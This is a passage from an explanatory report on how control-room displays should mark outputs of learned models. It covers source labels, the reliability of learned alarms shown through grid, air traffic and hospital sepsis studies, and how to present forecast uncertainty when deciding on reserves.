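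For outputs that are only partly learned, the useful test is to replace the learned part with something simple, such as yesterday's value or no correction, and see whether the operator would act differently.

When a physical model includes a learned correction, operators should be told if a decision depends on that correction. For example, a power line sags as it heats up, so its rating (the most power it may carry) depends on the weather. Suppose a heat equation gives the Alder–Birch line a rating of 400 megawatts this afternoon, and a learned model fitted to past readings from sensors on the line adds 25, so the screen shows 425. At a flow of 380 megawatts, the line is within its limit with or without the correction. At 410, the line is overloaded according to the equation but not according to the corrected rating, so the decision to leave it alone rests entirely on the learned part. Engineers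 can also remove the need to tell operators by limiting the correction. If they cap it at 10 megawatts and have already taken 15 off the rating as a safety margin, the learned part can't raise the rating above the 400 megawatts that the equation gives.

A rule-based optimiser that uses a learned forecast needs a different label, one that shows the forecast and the value at which the proposal would change. Suppose a program proposes how much reserve to hold for the evening peak, using written rules that require 300 megawatts if demand stays below 4,300 and 450 megawatts above that. The learned forecast is 4,200. On an ordinary evening it is typically wrong by about 60 megawatts, so the proposal would probably be the same with a perfect forecast. On a very cold evening the typical error might be 150, and the proposal could easily be wrong even though the rules are working as intended. The label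 "produced by a learned model" would be false, because the rules produce the proposal, and it wouldn't identify the forecast as the source of the error. With the label "uses demand forecast of 4,200; changes above 4,300", the operator would know to watch whether demand is likely to pass 4,300.

An alarm with a fixed threshold can do without a source label, even if engineers used data to choose the threshold. For example, they might set a transformer alarm at 95 °C after going through three years of records to find a limit that would trigger it less than once a week in normal running. The operator can compare the temperature with the limit, which stays the same until somebody changes it and signs for the change. If software resets the limit every night from recent readings, the rule is no longer fixed, and the alarm should be treated as a learned one.

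The table covers six outputs on a fictional grid operator's screen. The last detects a broken conductor that has fallen on dry ground. Such a line may draw so little current that ordinary protection doesn't react. Detecting it is a real use of neural networks, and *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from IEEE PSRC, a committee of power engineers, lists it among emerging applications.

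| Output | Where it comes from | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage at Birch, where the meter has failed | Nearby readings and network equations | No source label; keep the usual "estimated" flag | No patterns from past data |
| Demand at 18:00 | Models fitted to years of demand and weather | Permanent source label with version | May fail on unfamiliar days and may change after retraining |
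| Rating of the Alder–Birch line | Heat equation plus a learned correction | Label only while the flow lies between the two ratings | At other times the correction changes nothing the operator does |
| Proposal to hold 300 MW of reserve | Written rules applied to the demand forecast | Name the forecast and the demand at which the proposal changes | The weak point is the input |
| Transformer alarm at 95 °C | Fixed limit that engineers chose from records | No source label; show the limit | The operator can check it by eye |
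| Fallen-conductor alarm | Neural network reading current patterns | Permanent source label | There is no limit to check it against |

The full trace of learned-model influence belongs in the inventory, where engineers and investigators can find it, and the screen should show only the part that an operator could use. A rule that labels everything downstream of a learned model would be simpler than the third and fourth decisions, and easier to audit and to defend after an accident. Here it would mark four outputs out of six. But once the site runs its contingency analysis an hour ahead on forecast demand, the rule would also mark every line in the contingency list and each decision a colleague took from it.

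An inventory also goes out of date. After any software release, retraining or change of supplier, a learned model may be producing an unlabelled output that looks the same as before, so somebody has to be responsible for the list and check it each time.

The source of a displayed value can change from a learned model to a conventional method in the middle of a shift. The CISA guidance advises owners to set thresholds for falling back from an AI system to a conventional one. If the learned demand forecast drops out at 15:00 and last week's demand curve replaces it, a tag fixed on the chart will be wrong until the forecast comes back. The software should instead attach a source to every value it produces and build the tag from that. The same field can go into the event log, where the guidance recommends a distinct identity for AI, so that an investigator later sees the source the operator saw.

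### Choosing the words

"AI" is the obvious label but probably the worst one, because it doesn't distinguish learned models from other software. The definition in the CISA guidance is broad enough to include ladder logic, the simple if-this-then-that programming that has run factory equipment for decades. The European Union's list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems has one for expert systems, search and optimisation alongside those for machine learning. Under either scheme, the rule-based reserve program above could be labelled "AI" as correctly as the neural network. The labelling experiments showed that the word also brings up opinions unrelated to the tool. An operator who knows AI mainly from chatbots may expect invented facts, but a demand forecast doesn't go wrong in that way.

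"Model forecast" avoids those associations but doesn't distinguish learned models from other models. Grid operators use "model" for the network description in their physics-based tools, and conventional weather forecasts also come from models. "Learned forecast" is accurate and short, but operators who haven't heard the term won't understand it, so it needs a few minutes of explanation in training.

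A tool name with a version number, such as "Demand 4.2", is the least informative label for a newcomer and the most informative for an experienced operator, who can connect it to a track record. An operator may know that version 4.1 forecasts too high on foggy mornings. When the label changes to 4.2, the operator has a reason to stop relying on that knowledge until the new version has run on some foggy mornings. Operators also pass numbers to each other by telephone all day, and they can say "Demand has 4,200" on a call, whereas a small icon would be lost.

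Version numbers stop helping if they change too often. If a vendor retrains the model every night, the operator sees 365 versions a year and will soon ignore the number. It would be better to change the visible version only when engineers have compared the old and new outputs and found a difference an operator might notice. The display would then show "new" beside the number for a couple of weeks, with a sentence on what changed. The log should still record every nightly version.

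None of the labelling experiments with operators compared these wordings, so the choice between them rests on argument. For most sites, it seems best to show "learned" with the tool's name and version on the screen, and to put the statement of limits one click away. The tool's name should be plain, because a brand name like "GridGenius" could affect operators much as the word "expert" affected people in the pedigree studies.

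Labels that say a person has checked a recommendation need particular care. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, had 181 people rate how well three fictional applicants suited a job, see a recommendation, and then rate each applicant again. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the recommendation, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. People who saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system, without further comment, moved by 0.06 on average. Those who also read that an experienced colleague had verified it moved by 0.33. When the recommendation supposedly came from a colleague who had used the AI, people moved by 0.25, which did not differ significantly from 0.06.

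This evidence comes from hiring, which is very different from control room work. Individual differences within each group were larger than the gap between the groups, and the result for verification only just passed the researchers' threshold (p = 0.011, against a required 0.0125). They also didn't test whether the recommendations deserved the extra weight. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and the risk for a control room is clear enough. An engineer who writes "validated" on a screen probably means that the model passed its trials last year, but an operator may take it to mean that somebody has checked this number. If nobody has, the word should be removed or replaced with a reliability statement that gives a date and a scope, such as "tested on the winters of 2024 and 2025".

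### Where the mark goes

Aviation has long put more and less official information in front of the same person. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* reports an online survey of 108 airline, corporate and private pilots about times when two sources in the cockpit disagreed. The disagreements were most often about weather, and typically between a certified instrument in the panel and an uncertified app on an electronic flight bag, which is usually a tablet. Most pilots trusted the certified source, citing its accuracy, its reliability, how recent its data was and what they knew about where the data came from. Most also acted on it, citing their trust in it, their training on it, their obligation to use it and the fact that it showed the more hazardous situation.

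These are pilots' own accounts from memory, so they are better evidence of how pilots justify a choice than of what they did. The certified instruments may also have been better. Still, the pilots' reasons are instructive because very few of them would fit on a label. "Certified" works as a mark because it is backed by an approval process, a training course and a rule about which source to use, all of which "learned" lacks. If the learned forecast and the old one disagree by 200 megawatts, the operator can't tell from a tag which to plan on. The site needs a written procedure, such as planning reserve on the higher figure whenever the gap exceeds 150 megawatts. This follows the pilots' habit of acting on the more hazardous indication, and it costs some money on evenings when the lower figure was right.

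Some of the pilots in the survey acted on the certified source partly because it was the more alarming one. The survey gives less indication of what they would do if the panel showed nothing alarming and the tablet showed a storm. That case matters most for a control room, because it is what happens when a new learned tool detects something that the old system misses.

Position on the screen can also mark an output as learned. A separate advisory area, like the pilot's tablet, keeps learned outputs apart from measurements without a label on each one. This suits suggestions and learned diagnoses, which the operator has to consider before acting. It works badly for forecasts, because an operator judges a demand forecast largely by checking whether actual demand has been following it, and that is easier with both lines on one chart. A dashed line for the forecast, with the tool's name at its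 end, and a solid line for measured demand mark the difference well enough.

Mixing learned outputs with other values is most dangerous where a learned value replaces a measurement. Chemical plants often do this. A laboratory may test a product's purity only every few hours, so a "soft sensor" estimates it minute by minute from temperatures, pressures and flows. The estimate can appear in the same kind of box, with the same units, as an instrument reading. If the feed changes to something outside the soft sensor's training data, the estimate may stay steady while the purity falls. The source label should therefore be permanent and right beside the number, with the time and value of the last laboratory result next to it. Many control systems already attach short codes to values that are old, estimated or typed in by hand. The label for a learned estimate can go in the same position, so operators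 won't have to learn a new place to look.

Pop-ups are a bad way to show where a recommendation comes from. If a forecast updates every five minutes, a notice with each update would appear 144 times in a 12-hour shift, and the operator would soon be closing them unread. Some would cover a line diagram when the operator needed it. An interruption makes sense only when the source changes, such as when the system switches from the learned forecast to last week's curve. Even then, a message that stays in the corner until the operator acknowledges it may be enough. Out-of-range warnings need a separate decision about whether to interrupt, because they can be a reason to stop and check.

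Under ISA-101 and ISA-18.2, the widely used standards for process displays and alarm management, designers commonly draw ordinary values in greys and keep bright colours for alarms, so that a red or yellow patch is visible from across the room. Bright badges on learned outputs make alarms harder to find, as when an orange alarm appears on a screen with 30 orange badges. A letter, border or line style in the same grey as the surrounding text avoids this problem, and also works for colour-blind operators and on black-and-white printouts. A learned alarm can use the normal alarm colours, since they show priority, and carry its label in text.

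### The case against marking everything

If a site tags every learned output, a screen that shows a hundred of them will have little room for readable tags. An operator trying to find one voltage during a disturbance will also have to look past all the tags.

Marks also become less informative as more values carry them. In information theory, an event with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so a rare mark tells an operator more than a common one. Seeing a mark on a value conveys about 4.3 bits if 5 of 100 values are marked, but only about 0.07 bits if 95 are. At that point, the absence of a mark on the other five is more informative. A site that reaches this point should instead tag the values that come from instruments or physical equations, which operators would use to check the rest. This may happen soon, since ERCOT already expects learned tools to give its operators recommendations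 in critical moments as well as forecasts.

The best argument for marking every learned output is that a missing mark then has a definite meaning. With selective marking, an operator who sees no label on the line rating can't tell whether the figure has no learned part or has one that doesn't matter at the moment. Some operators will take "unmarked" to mean "measured", and may check those values less. Training can prevent some of this confusion, and so can letting operators click any value, marked or not, to see its source. This gives curious operators and investigators the complete answer without taking up space on the main display.

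To test whether a mark should stay on the main display, a designer can write down what an operator should do on seeing it. "Compare it with the last laboratory result" and "check the line flow before accepting" are good answers. If the only answer anyone can think of is "be careful", operators won't know how to respond either, and the mark can go into the detail view with the rest.

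## Marking alarms raised by learned models

An alarm is meant to make someone act, so in principle the operator already knows what to do when one appears. If the alarm comes from a learned model, the operator first has to decide whether to believe it.

### A score and a threshold

The transformer alarm sounds when the temperature reaches 95 °C, and the operator can see both the temperature and the limit. A learned alarm sounds when a model's score reaches a threshold that an engineer, often the vendor's, has picked. For the fallen-conductor alarm, a neural network might turn each minute's readings of electrical current into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that a line is down.

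Lowering the alarm threshold catches more fallen lines but also produces more false alarms. Someone has to choose the threshold, and with a purchased tool they may have done so before the tool reached the site.

An alarm that sounds for a real event is a hit, and one that sounds without a real event is a false alarm. A real event that sets off no alarm is a miss. The hit rate is the share of real events that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful minutes in which it sounds. When an alarm sounds, the operator wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real. It depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is how often real events happen.

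Suppose a real event occurs in one minute out of 10,000, or about once a week. A model catches 95% of events and raises a false alarm in 1% of uneventful minutes. Over the 1,440 minutes in a day, it would catch an average of 0.137 events and raise 14.4 false alarms. An operator who investigated every alarm would find a real event only 0.9% of the time. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, the model would raise 0.144 false alarms a day, and 49% of its alarms would be real.

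Engineers can't get from the first case to the second by raising the threshold. Textbooks usually assume that scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for eventful minutes and one for uneventful ones. If so, a threshold high enough to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would also cut the hit rate from 95% to about 60%. About 37% of the alarms would be real, but two in five events would raise no alarm. Keeping the 95% hit rate takes a better model or better sensors.

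A vendor could truthfully say that the first model is right in 99% of all minutes, but an alarm that never sounds would be right in 99.99% of them. If the vendor tested the model on equal numbers of events and uneventful minutes, it could also truthfully say that 99% of the alarms were real. A buyer should ask what share of alarms would be real at the site's own base rate.

This calculation is too simple because it treats every minute as separate. A loose sensor may hold the score above the threshold for 20 minutes, which the operator sees as one alarm, so 14 false minutes a day might mean only three or four false alarms. A real event that lasts an hour also gives the model 60 chances to detect it. Before quoting a share, a site should count episodes rather than minutes in its own records.

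### When most alarms are false

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments on this effect, with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system checked, about every ten seconds, whether a container of product was faulty. The system flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were real. The students practised on 100 containers, and then the researchers told them the exact counts.

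Students acted on almost all alarms where at least 70% were real. They acted on about 16% in the second half of the experiment where only 10% were real. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

Those 16 students had good reason to ignore the alarms. They could not check them, and they lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so they made the most correct decisions by ignoring alarms that were usually wrong. This also left them more time for the orders. In a plant, a missed fault may cost a thousand times as much as a needless check, so even an alarm that is usually wrong can be worth checking, but the operator has no extra time to check it.

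In the second experiment, 80 students could open the underlying data before deciding. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the orders. Students almost never ignored alarms. Even when only 10% of alarms were real, they checked nearly all of them and got 98% of their decisions on alarms right. The group whose alarms were 90% real got 87% right, because they often acted without checking. But checking left less time for orders. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, students completed about 60 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

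Making the check almost twice as long barely changed the pattern in a third experiment, in which three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. However, adding another task to the students' workload had an effect in the fourth experiment. A check that operators use readily on a quiet night may therefore help them less during a disturbance.

Giving operators a quick way to check a learned alarm probably matters more than labelling it. If an autoencoder raises the alarm, the screen can show the two or three readings that the model reconstructed least accurately, each next to its normal range. For a fallen-conductor alarm, the screen can show the current trace and any calls from customers on that line. Without such evidence, operators are in the same position as the students in the first experiment.

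False alarms might make people slower to act when an alarm sounds, and misses might make them keep looking when it is silent. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance". *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched an awkward gauge and pressed a key when it left its safe range. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials in which nothing was wrong. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

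After a true alarm, students with the perfect alarm and students whose alarm often missed failures both responded in 0.4 seconds. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.7 seconds, longer than the 0.9 seconds of students with no alarm. They also steered worse than students with no alarm, even when their own alarm was silent. False alarms damaged both the response to alarms and the reliance on silence, while misses damaged only the reliance on silence. Students with the miss-prone alarm learned to watch the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

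Manzey and colleagues didn't find that false alarms spill over in this way. Their students relied on silence whenever it was trustworthy, however many false alarms they had seen. The results may differ because Dixon and colleagues used a spoken alarm, which interrupts more than a red light does. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are more noticeable and more annoying than misses, and so may lower trust in the whole system. Both experiments used students and far more frequent events than a control room has, so neither settles what happens there. If Dixon and colleagues are right, a learned alarm that often goes off falsely takes operators' attention from other work even while it is silent.

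A learned alarm also needs some marking when it is silent, because an operator can't otherwise tell whether all is well, a sensor has failed or somebody has switched the alarm off. A status line such as "Fallen-conductor detection: running on 41 of 44 lines" would take up little space. It is also the natural place to warn operators of conditions that the training data didn't cover, since silence in those conditions is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

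### Conflict alerts in real traffic

Air traffic control has for decades used automatic conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may be about to come too close. The older systems project the aircraft's paths forward by fixed rules rather than with a learned model, but they show how professionals deal with false alarms.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts at five facilities and judged 47% of them false. Contrary to what laboratory results would predict, facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones. They also did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

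Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, looked at several kinds of alert in towers, approach control and en-route centres. Most alerts drew no response from controllers, and many were very brief. The lack of response could reflect a severe cry-wolf effect, but controllers may have already dealt with many of the conflicts, or the conflicts may have resolved themselves within seconds. An override rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

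Controllers watch the radar continuously, so an alert often repeats something they already know. Manzey and colleagues' first group had only the alarm to go on. When a learned alarm covers equipment that nobody watches closely, operators are closer to the students' position than to the controllers', so the reassuring result from air traffic may not apply.

The 47% is also low compared with the rates at some sites. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace were false. About 0.6% were real, close to the 0.9% in the worked example. The paper warns that if frequent false alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may start to disregard those alarms too. A learned alarm with a poor record should at least have its own sound, or make no sound.

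On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the findings of the US accident investigation board, which Homendy chairs. A conflict alert was audible about 20 seconds before the collision. Less than two seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. The crew's own radio blocked part of that instruction. They replied that they could see the airliner and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. He was talking to another aircraft when the two collided.

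The controller recalled noticing the conflict in his own scan of the traffic, so it isn't certain how much the alert contributed. He didn't ignore the conflict, but he was busy, and the investigators thought he expected the crew to keep clear, as crews had many times before. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that conflict alerts were common at the airport and that controllers might have become desensitised to them. The alert also looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was. She thought clearer signs of severity would reduce the mental load on controllers and speed up their responses.

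### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

The best-documented learned alarm in everyday use warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, so hospitals have good reason to tolerate some false alarms.

Epic, which sells hospital record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Researchers usually summarise such a model by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Outside tests of Epic's first model gave results from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

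Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers set each site's threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

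Results at two of the sites show how the base rate affects the share of alarms that are correct. The model wrongly flagged 12% of patients without sepsis at Oregon Health & Science University and 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Yet 26% of the patients it flagged in Oregon had sepsis, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, because sepsis was about three and a half times as common among the Oregon patients.

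The results look much worse if each score is counted separately, as it would be if staff had to respond to every alert. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis, so staff would have had to assess 24 to 69 alerts for each case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts would still have been false.

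The alarm threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those thresholds, a score of 30 would have set off the alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. If two refineries buy the same learned alarm, neither can assume that the other's threshold or reliability statement applies to it.

The absence of an alarm could also mislead staff. Between 97% and 99% of the patients the model did not flag were free of sepsis, yet it missed 40% of the cases. Most patients don't get sepsis, so with almost any alarm, most of the patients it doesn't flag will be free of it. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, when the model can't score patients reliably. Staff who took the lack of an alarm as reassurance would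 have been wrong about these patients too. The researchers added that their accuracy figures may be somewhat high, because an alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that later define a case of sepsis.

Wong and colleagues measured how accurate the alerts were, but not how staff responded to them. Henry and colleagues measured staff responses in 2022 for a different sepsis system, TREWS, at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those, whereas they override most drug-safety alerts. That year, Tarabichi and colleagues also reported a randomised trial of Epic's first model in an emergency department. Patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when their alerts went to both clinicians and pharmacists, compared with 3.0 hours when the alerts stayed hidden. So even a fairly inaccurate alarm can be useful if particular people are assigned to respond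 to it.

### What to show with the alarm

An operator can learn from a source label alone that there is no limit to look up, but not how often the alarm is real. The operator would want to treat an alarm that is real once in 106 times very differently from one that is real every other time.

A reliability statement can tell operators how often an alarm is real by giving a count, such as "3 of the last 40 were real". Manzey and colleagues gave students this kind of information, and many of them used it to ignore the alarm, so a site that displays a low share without offering a way to check alarms encourages its operators to do the same. Small counts are also imprecise, because 3 out of 40 is compatible with a long-run share from about 3% to 20%. Someone also has to record whether each alarm was real, including those that nobody followed up.

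A manager can also use the count to work out how much time checking takes. If each check takes five minutes, the alarm in the first worked example takes about nine hours of checking for every real event it finds. That is worth it for a compressor whose failure would stop the plant for a week. But it comes to more than an hour a day, and an operator on a busy shift may not be the right person to do the checking.

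A graded alarm has two or more levels that show how likely the event is, so it is in effect a coarse confidence display. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988 and tested it on only four people. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave 60 people either an ordinary two-state alarm or one that split the same alerts into red alarms and amber warnings. People acted on about 70% of the ordinary alarms, 43% of which were real. With the graded system, they acted on 99% of the red alarms, 88% of which were real, and on 31% of the amber warnings, 29% of which were real.

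People with the graded alarm also got more of their other work done. When Wiczorek and Manzey let people check the data, they made equally good decisions with both kinds of alarm, but the graded alarm still saved time. People checked 92% of the ordinary alarms and the same share of the amber warnings, but only 37% of the red alarms.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared alarm systems with two, three and four levels, counting "all clear" as a level. The 44 students who used them couldn't check the alarms. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and each system flagged 68. Students made fewer needless repairs with the three- and four-level systems, but the number of faults they missed didn't differ significantly.

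Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do we really need more stages?*, then tested a simpler alarm in a similar experiment with 60 students. One group had a two-state alarm with a higher threshold, so it sounded less often and 69% of its alarms were real. This group missed the fewest faults, even though their alarm missed more than any other group's, because they acted on essentially every alarm.

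The last two columns of the table are estimates, based on the assumption that students who acted on only some of the alerts of one colour picked them at random, since they could not tell those alerts apart.

| Alarm system | Alerts per 100 containers (real ones) | Alerts acted on | Faults repaired, out of 30 | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, low threshold | 68 red (29) | 38 | 16 | 22 |
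| Three levels | 16 red (14), 52 yellow (15) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 17 | 11 |
| Four levels | 16 red (14), 18 amber (9), 34 yellow (6) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 20 | 9 |
| Two-state, higher threshold | about 34 red (23) | all | 23 | 11 |

The students with four levels acted on nearly every red alert, most of the amber ones and almost none of the yellow, much as if they had a two-state alarm with a higher threshold. A site considering more levels should therefore first ask whether its threshold is too low. However, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) argued in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* that some false alarms are worth having because misses are so serious. Few engineers would also want to defend a higher threshold after an accident that the lower one would have given warning of.

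Real events were also very common in these experiments. In a control room with one event in 10,000 minutes, two alarm levels could work quite differently. With the model from the worked example, a red alarm at the threshold that catches 60% of events would sound about once every four days and be real 37% of the time. An amber warning at the threshold that catches 95% would appear 14 times a day and be real about once in 280 times. A warning that is so rarely real isn't worth an interruption, but it might be worth adding to a list that somebody reads at a quieter time.

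### Alarms and advisories

The alarm management standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, define an alarm as a signal of a condition that requires the operator to act within a limited time. Before adding an alarm, a site has to write down the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the action to take and the time available. ISA-18.2 suggests that operators can probably manage about 150 alarms a day at each operating position. Ten learned tools, each with the false-alarm rate from the first worked example, would raise 144 false alarms a day, leaving almost no room for conventional alarms.

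The fallen-conductor alarm easily passes this test because people can die if they touch the line, and the operator can switch the line off or send a crew within minutes. An autoencoder's message that a transformer's readings look unusual mostly fails, because nobody can write down what the operator should do. "Investigate" counts as a response only if staff at the site can specify what to look at, by when, and what to do if the check finds something.

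Messages that fail the test can go to a separate advisory list. ISA-18.2 calls such notices alerts and expects displays to keep them apart from alarms. Wong and colleagues suggested something similar for sepsis. Over a hospital stay, staff would have to assess four to eight alerts for each case of sepsis, which is too many to make an emergency call each time but reasonable for adding a patient to a watchlist.

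None of these experiments compared an advisory list with an alarm, and the list may go unread. Someone needs to be responsible for it, such as a maintenance engineer who goes through it every morning and records what each entry turned out to be. The list also suits only problems that develop slowly, such as a worn bearing, which can usually wait until morning. For fast events, such as a conductor falling in a field, the site has to choose between more false alarms and more misses, and the people who will answer the alarms should have a say in that choice.

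A site can also use the engineer's records to decide when to move a learned alarm from the list to the alarm system. It might start every new learned alarm on the list and move it once half of its entries have proved real and somebody has written down how operators should respond. It should move the alarm back if a retrained version does worse.

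## Showing uncertainty in forecasts

Operators act on a forecast hours before anyone knows whether it was right. Much of their skill lies in judging how wrong it could be, but a forecast drawn as a single line doesn't show its likely error.

### From the weather to the desk

A day-ahead wind forecast usually begins with numerical weather prediction, and the predicted wind speeds then have to be converted into megawatts. The conventional way to do this, according to *Quantifying the Influences on Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (2018), is to train a machine-learning model on past weather predictions and past output. Solar forecasts often work the same way. Demand forecasts use temperature, the time of day and past consumption, and ERCOT lists even a straight-line fit as a machine-learning technique.

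Learned models can now produce weather forecasts too. *GenCast* (2023) presents a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather. In a simplified test at 5,344 wind farm sites, the model forecast regional wind power better than a leading physics-based system.

Cote (2026), who directs forecasting at the vendor UL Solutions, says forecasts can reach grid operators through data feeds into the operator's own software or through displays that the vendor hosts. Either way, the operator usually sees a line labelled "wind" or "load", which helps explain why learned forecasts so often aren't recognized as AI.

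### Points, intervals, quantiles and ensembles

A point forecast is a single number, such as 10,000 megawatts of demand at 18:00. A prediction interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome, such as a 90% chance of 9,600 to 10,500 megawatts. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. If 10,500 megawatts is the 95th percentile, demand has a 5% chance of going higher. A 90% interval normally runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

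An ensemble is a set of complete alternative forecasts. A weather service might run its model 75 times from slightly different starting conditions, with each run giving a curve for the whole day. Ranking the 75 values for 18:00 gives the quantiles for that hour.

Vendors and researchers often call a prediction interval a "confidence interval". Bessa, Möhrlen and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts*, warn against this, because a confidence interval describes how precisely a sample estimates an average. After 1,000 similar evenings, engineers may know the average demand to within 20 megawatts, but demand the next evening can still differ from that average by 500 megawatts.

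### Checking an interval

Anyone with the records can check a 90% interval by counting how often it contained the outcome, which should be about nine times in ten. This takes a long record, because even a well-calibrated interval has about a 13% chance of missing four or more times in 20 evenings. Over 200 evenings it should miss about 20 times, and 35 misses would be strong evidence that it is too narrow.

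Misses above and below the forecast interval need to be counted separately. If all 20 misses in 200 evenings were above a 90% interval, the total would look right, but demand would have exceeded the forecast's 95th percentile on one evening in ten instead of one in twenty.

An interval can also contain demand at the stated rate and still be useless. Someone could take last year's evening peaks, cut off the highest and lowest 5%, and show the remaining range every night. It would contain demand about nine times in ten. Forecasters therefore also want an interval to be narrow, a quality they call sharpness, as long as it still contains demand at the stated rate.

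A forecast interval can be reliable on average and still miss often in certain conditions. Suppose an interval contains demand on 304 of 330 ordinary evenings but on only 25 of 35 very cold ones. It is right on 90% of evenings over the year, but on only 71% of the very cold ones. Bessa and colleagues insist that the interval's width should depend on the day's conditions. By their definition, an interval built from all past errors and drawn at the same width every day doesn't show forecast uncertainty.

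### How much reserve to hold

For the evening above, the point forecast is 10,000 megawatts and the 90% interval runs from 9,600 to 10,500. Each megawatt of reserve costs $20 for the hour, whether or not the operator needs it, and each megawatt of unmet demand costs $400. One more megawatt of reserve is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it, multiplied by $400, exceeds $20. So the operator should keep buying until that chance falls to 5%, which happens at the 95th percentile (1 − 20/400 = 0.95), the top of the interval. The best level of cover is therefore 10,500 megawatts, 500 above the point forecast.

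An operator who sees only a forecast of 10,000 megawatts has to guess how much reserve to hold. If the upper half of the forecast distribution is bell-shaped, holding 500 megawatts costs about $12,500 for the hour on average, including the reserve and the expected shortfall. Holding 200 megawatts costs about $22,600, and holding 1,000 costs about $20,000.

Grid operators have traditionally used a fixed rule instead of the guess, such as a percentage of forecast demand plus the size of the largest generator. Under a 3% rule, the operator here would hold 300 megawatts in reserve every evening. The operator needs half that when the 95th percentile is 150 megawatts above the forecast, and four times as much when it is 1,200 megawatts above.

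The 90% interval shows the best cover only at these prices. If a shortfall cost $4,000 per megawatt-hour, the best cover would be the 99.5th percentile, which the chart doesn't show. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would be about 780 megawatts above the forecast. Demand should exceed that level on only one evening in 200, so a year of records is barely enough to test it. Bessa and colleagues point out that rules for grid operators allow very little risk, so this far end of the distribution is the part that most needs to be accurate.

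An interval can also help an operator decide when to act. *Decision-making in energy markets under uncertainty* (Bessa, 2022) proposes forecasting how uncertain the next forecast will be, so that a grid operator can choose between paying for flexibility now and waiting. An operator whose gas unit takes six hours to start must commit it at noon for the evening peak, while one whose unit starts in an hour can wait for a later and usually narrower interval.

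### Selling wind power before a storm

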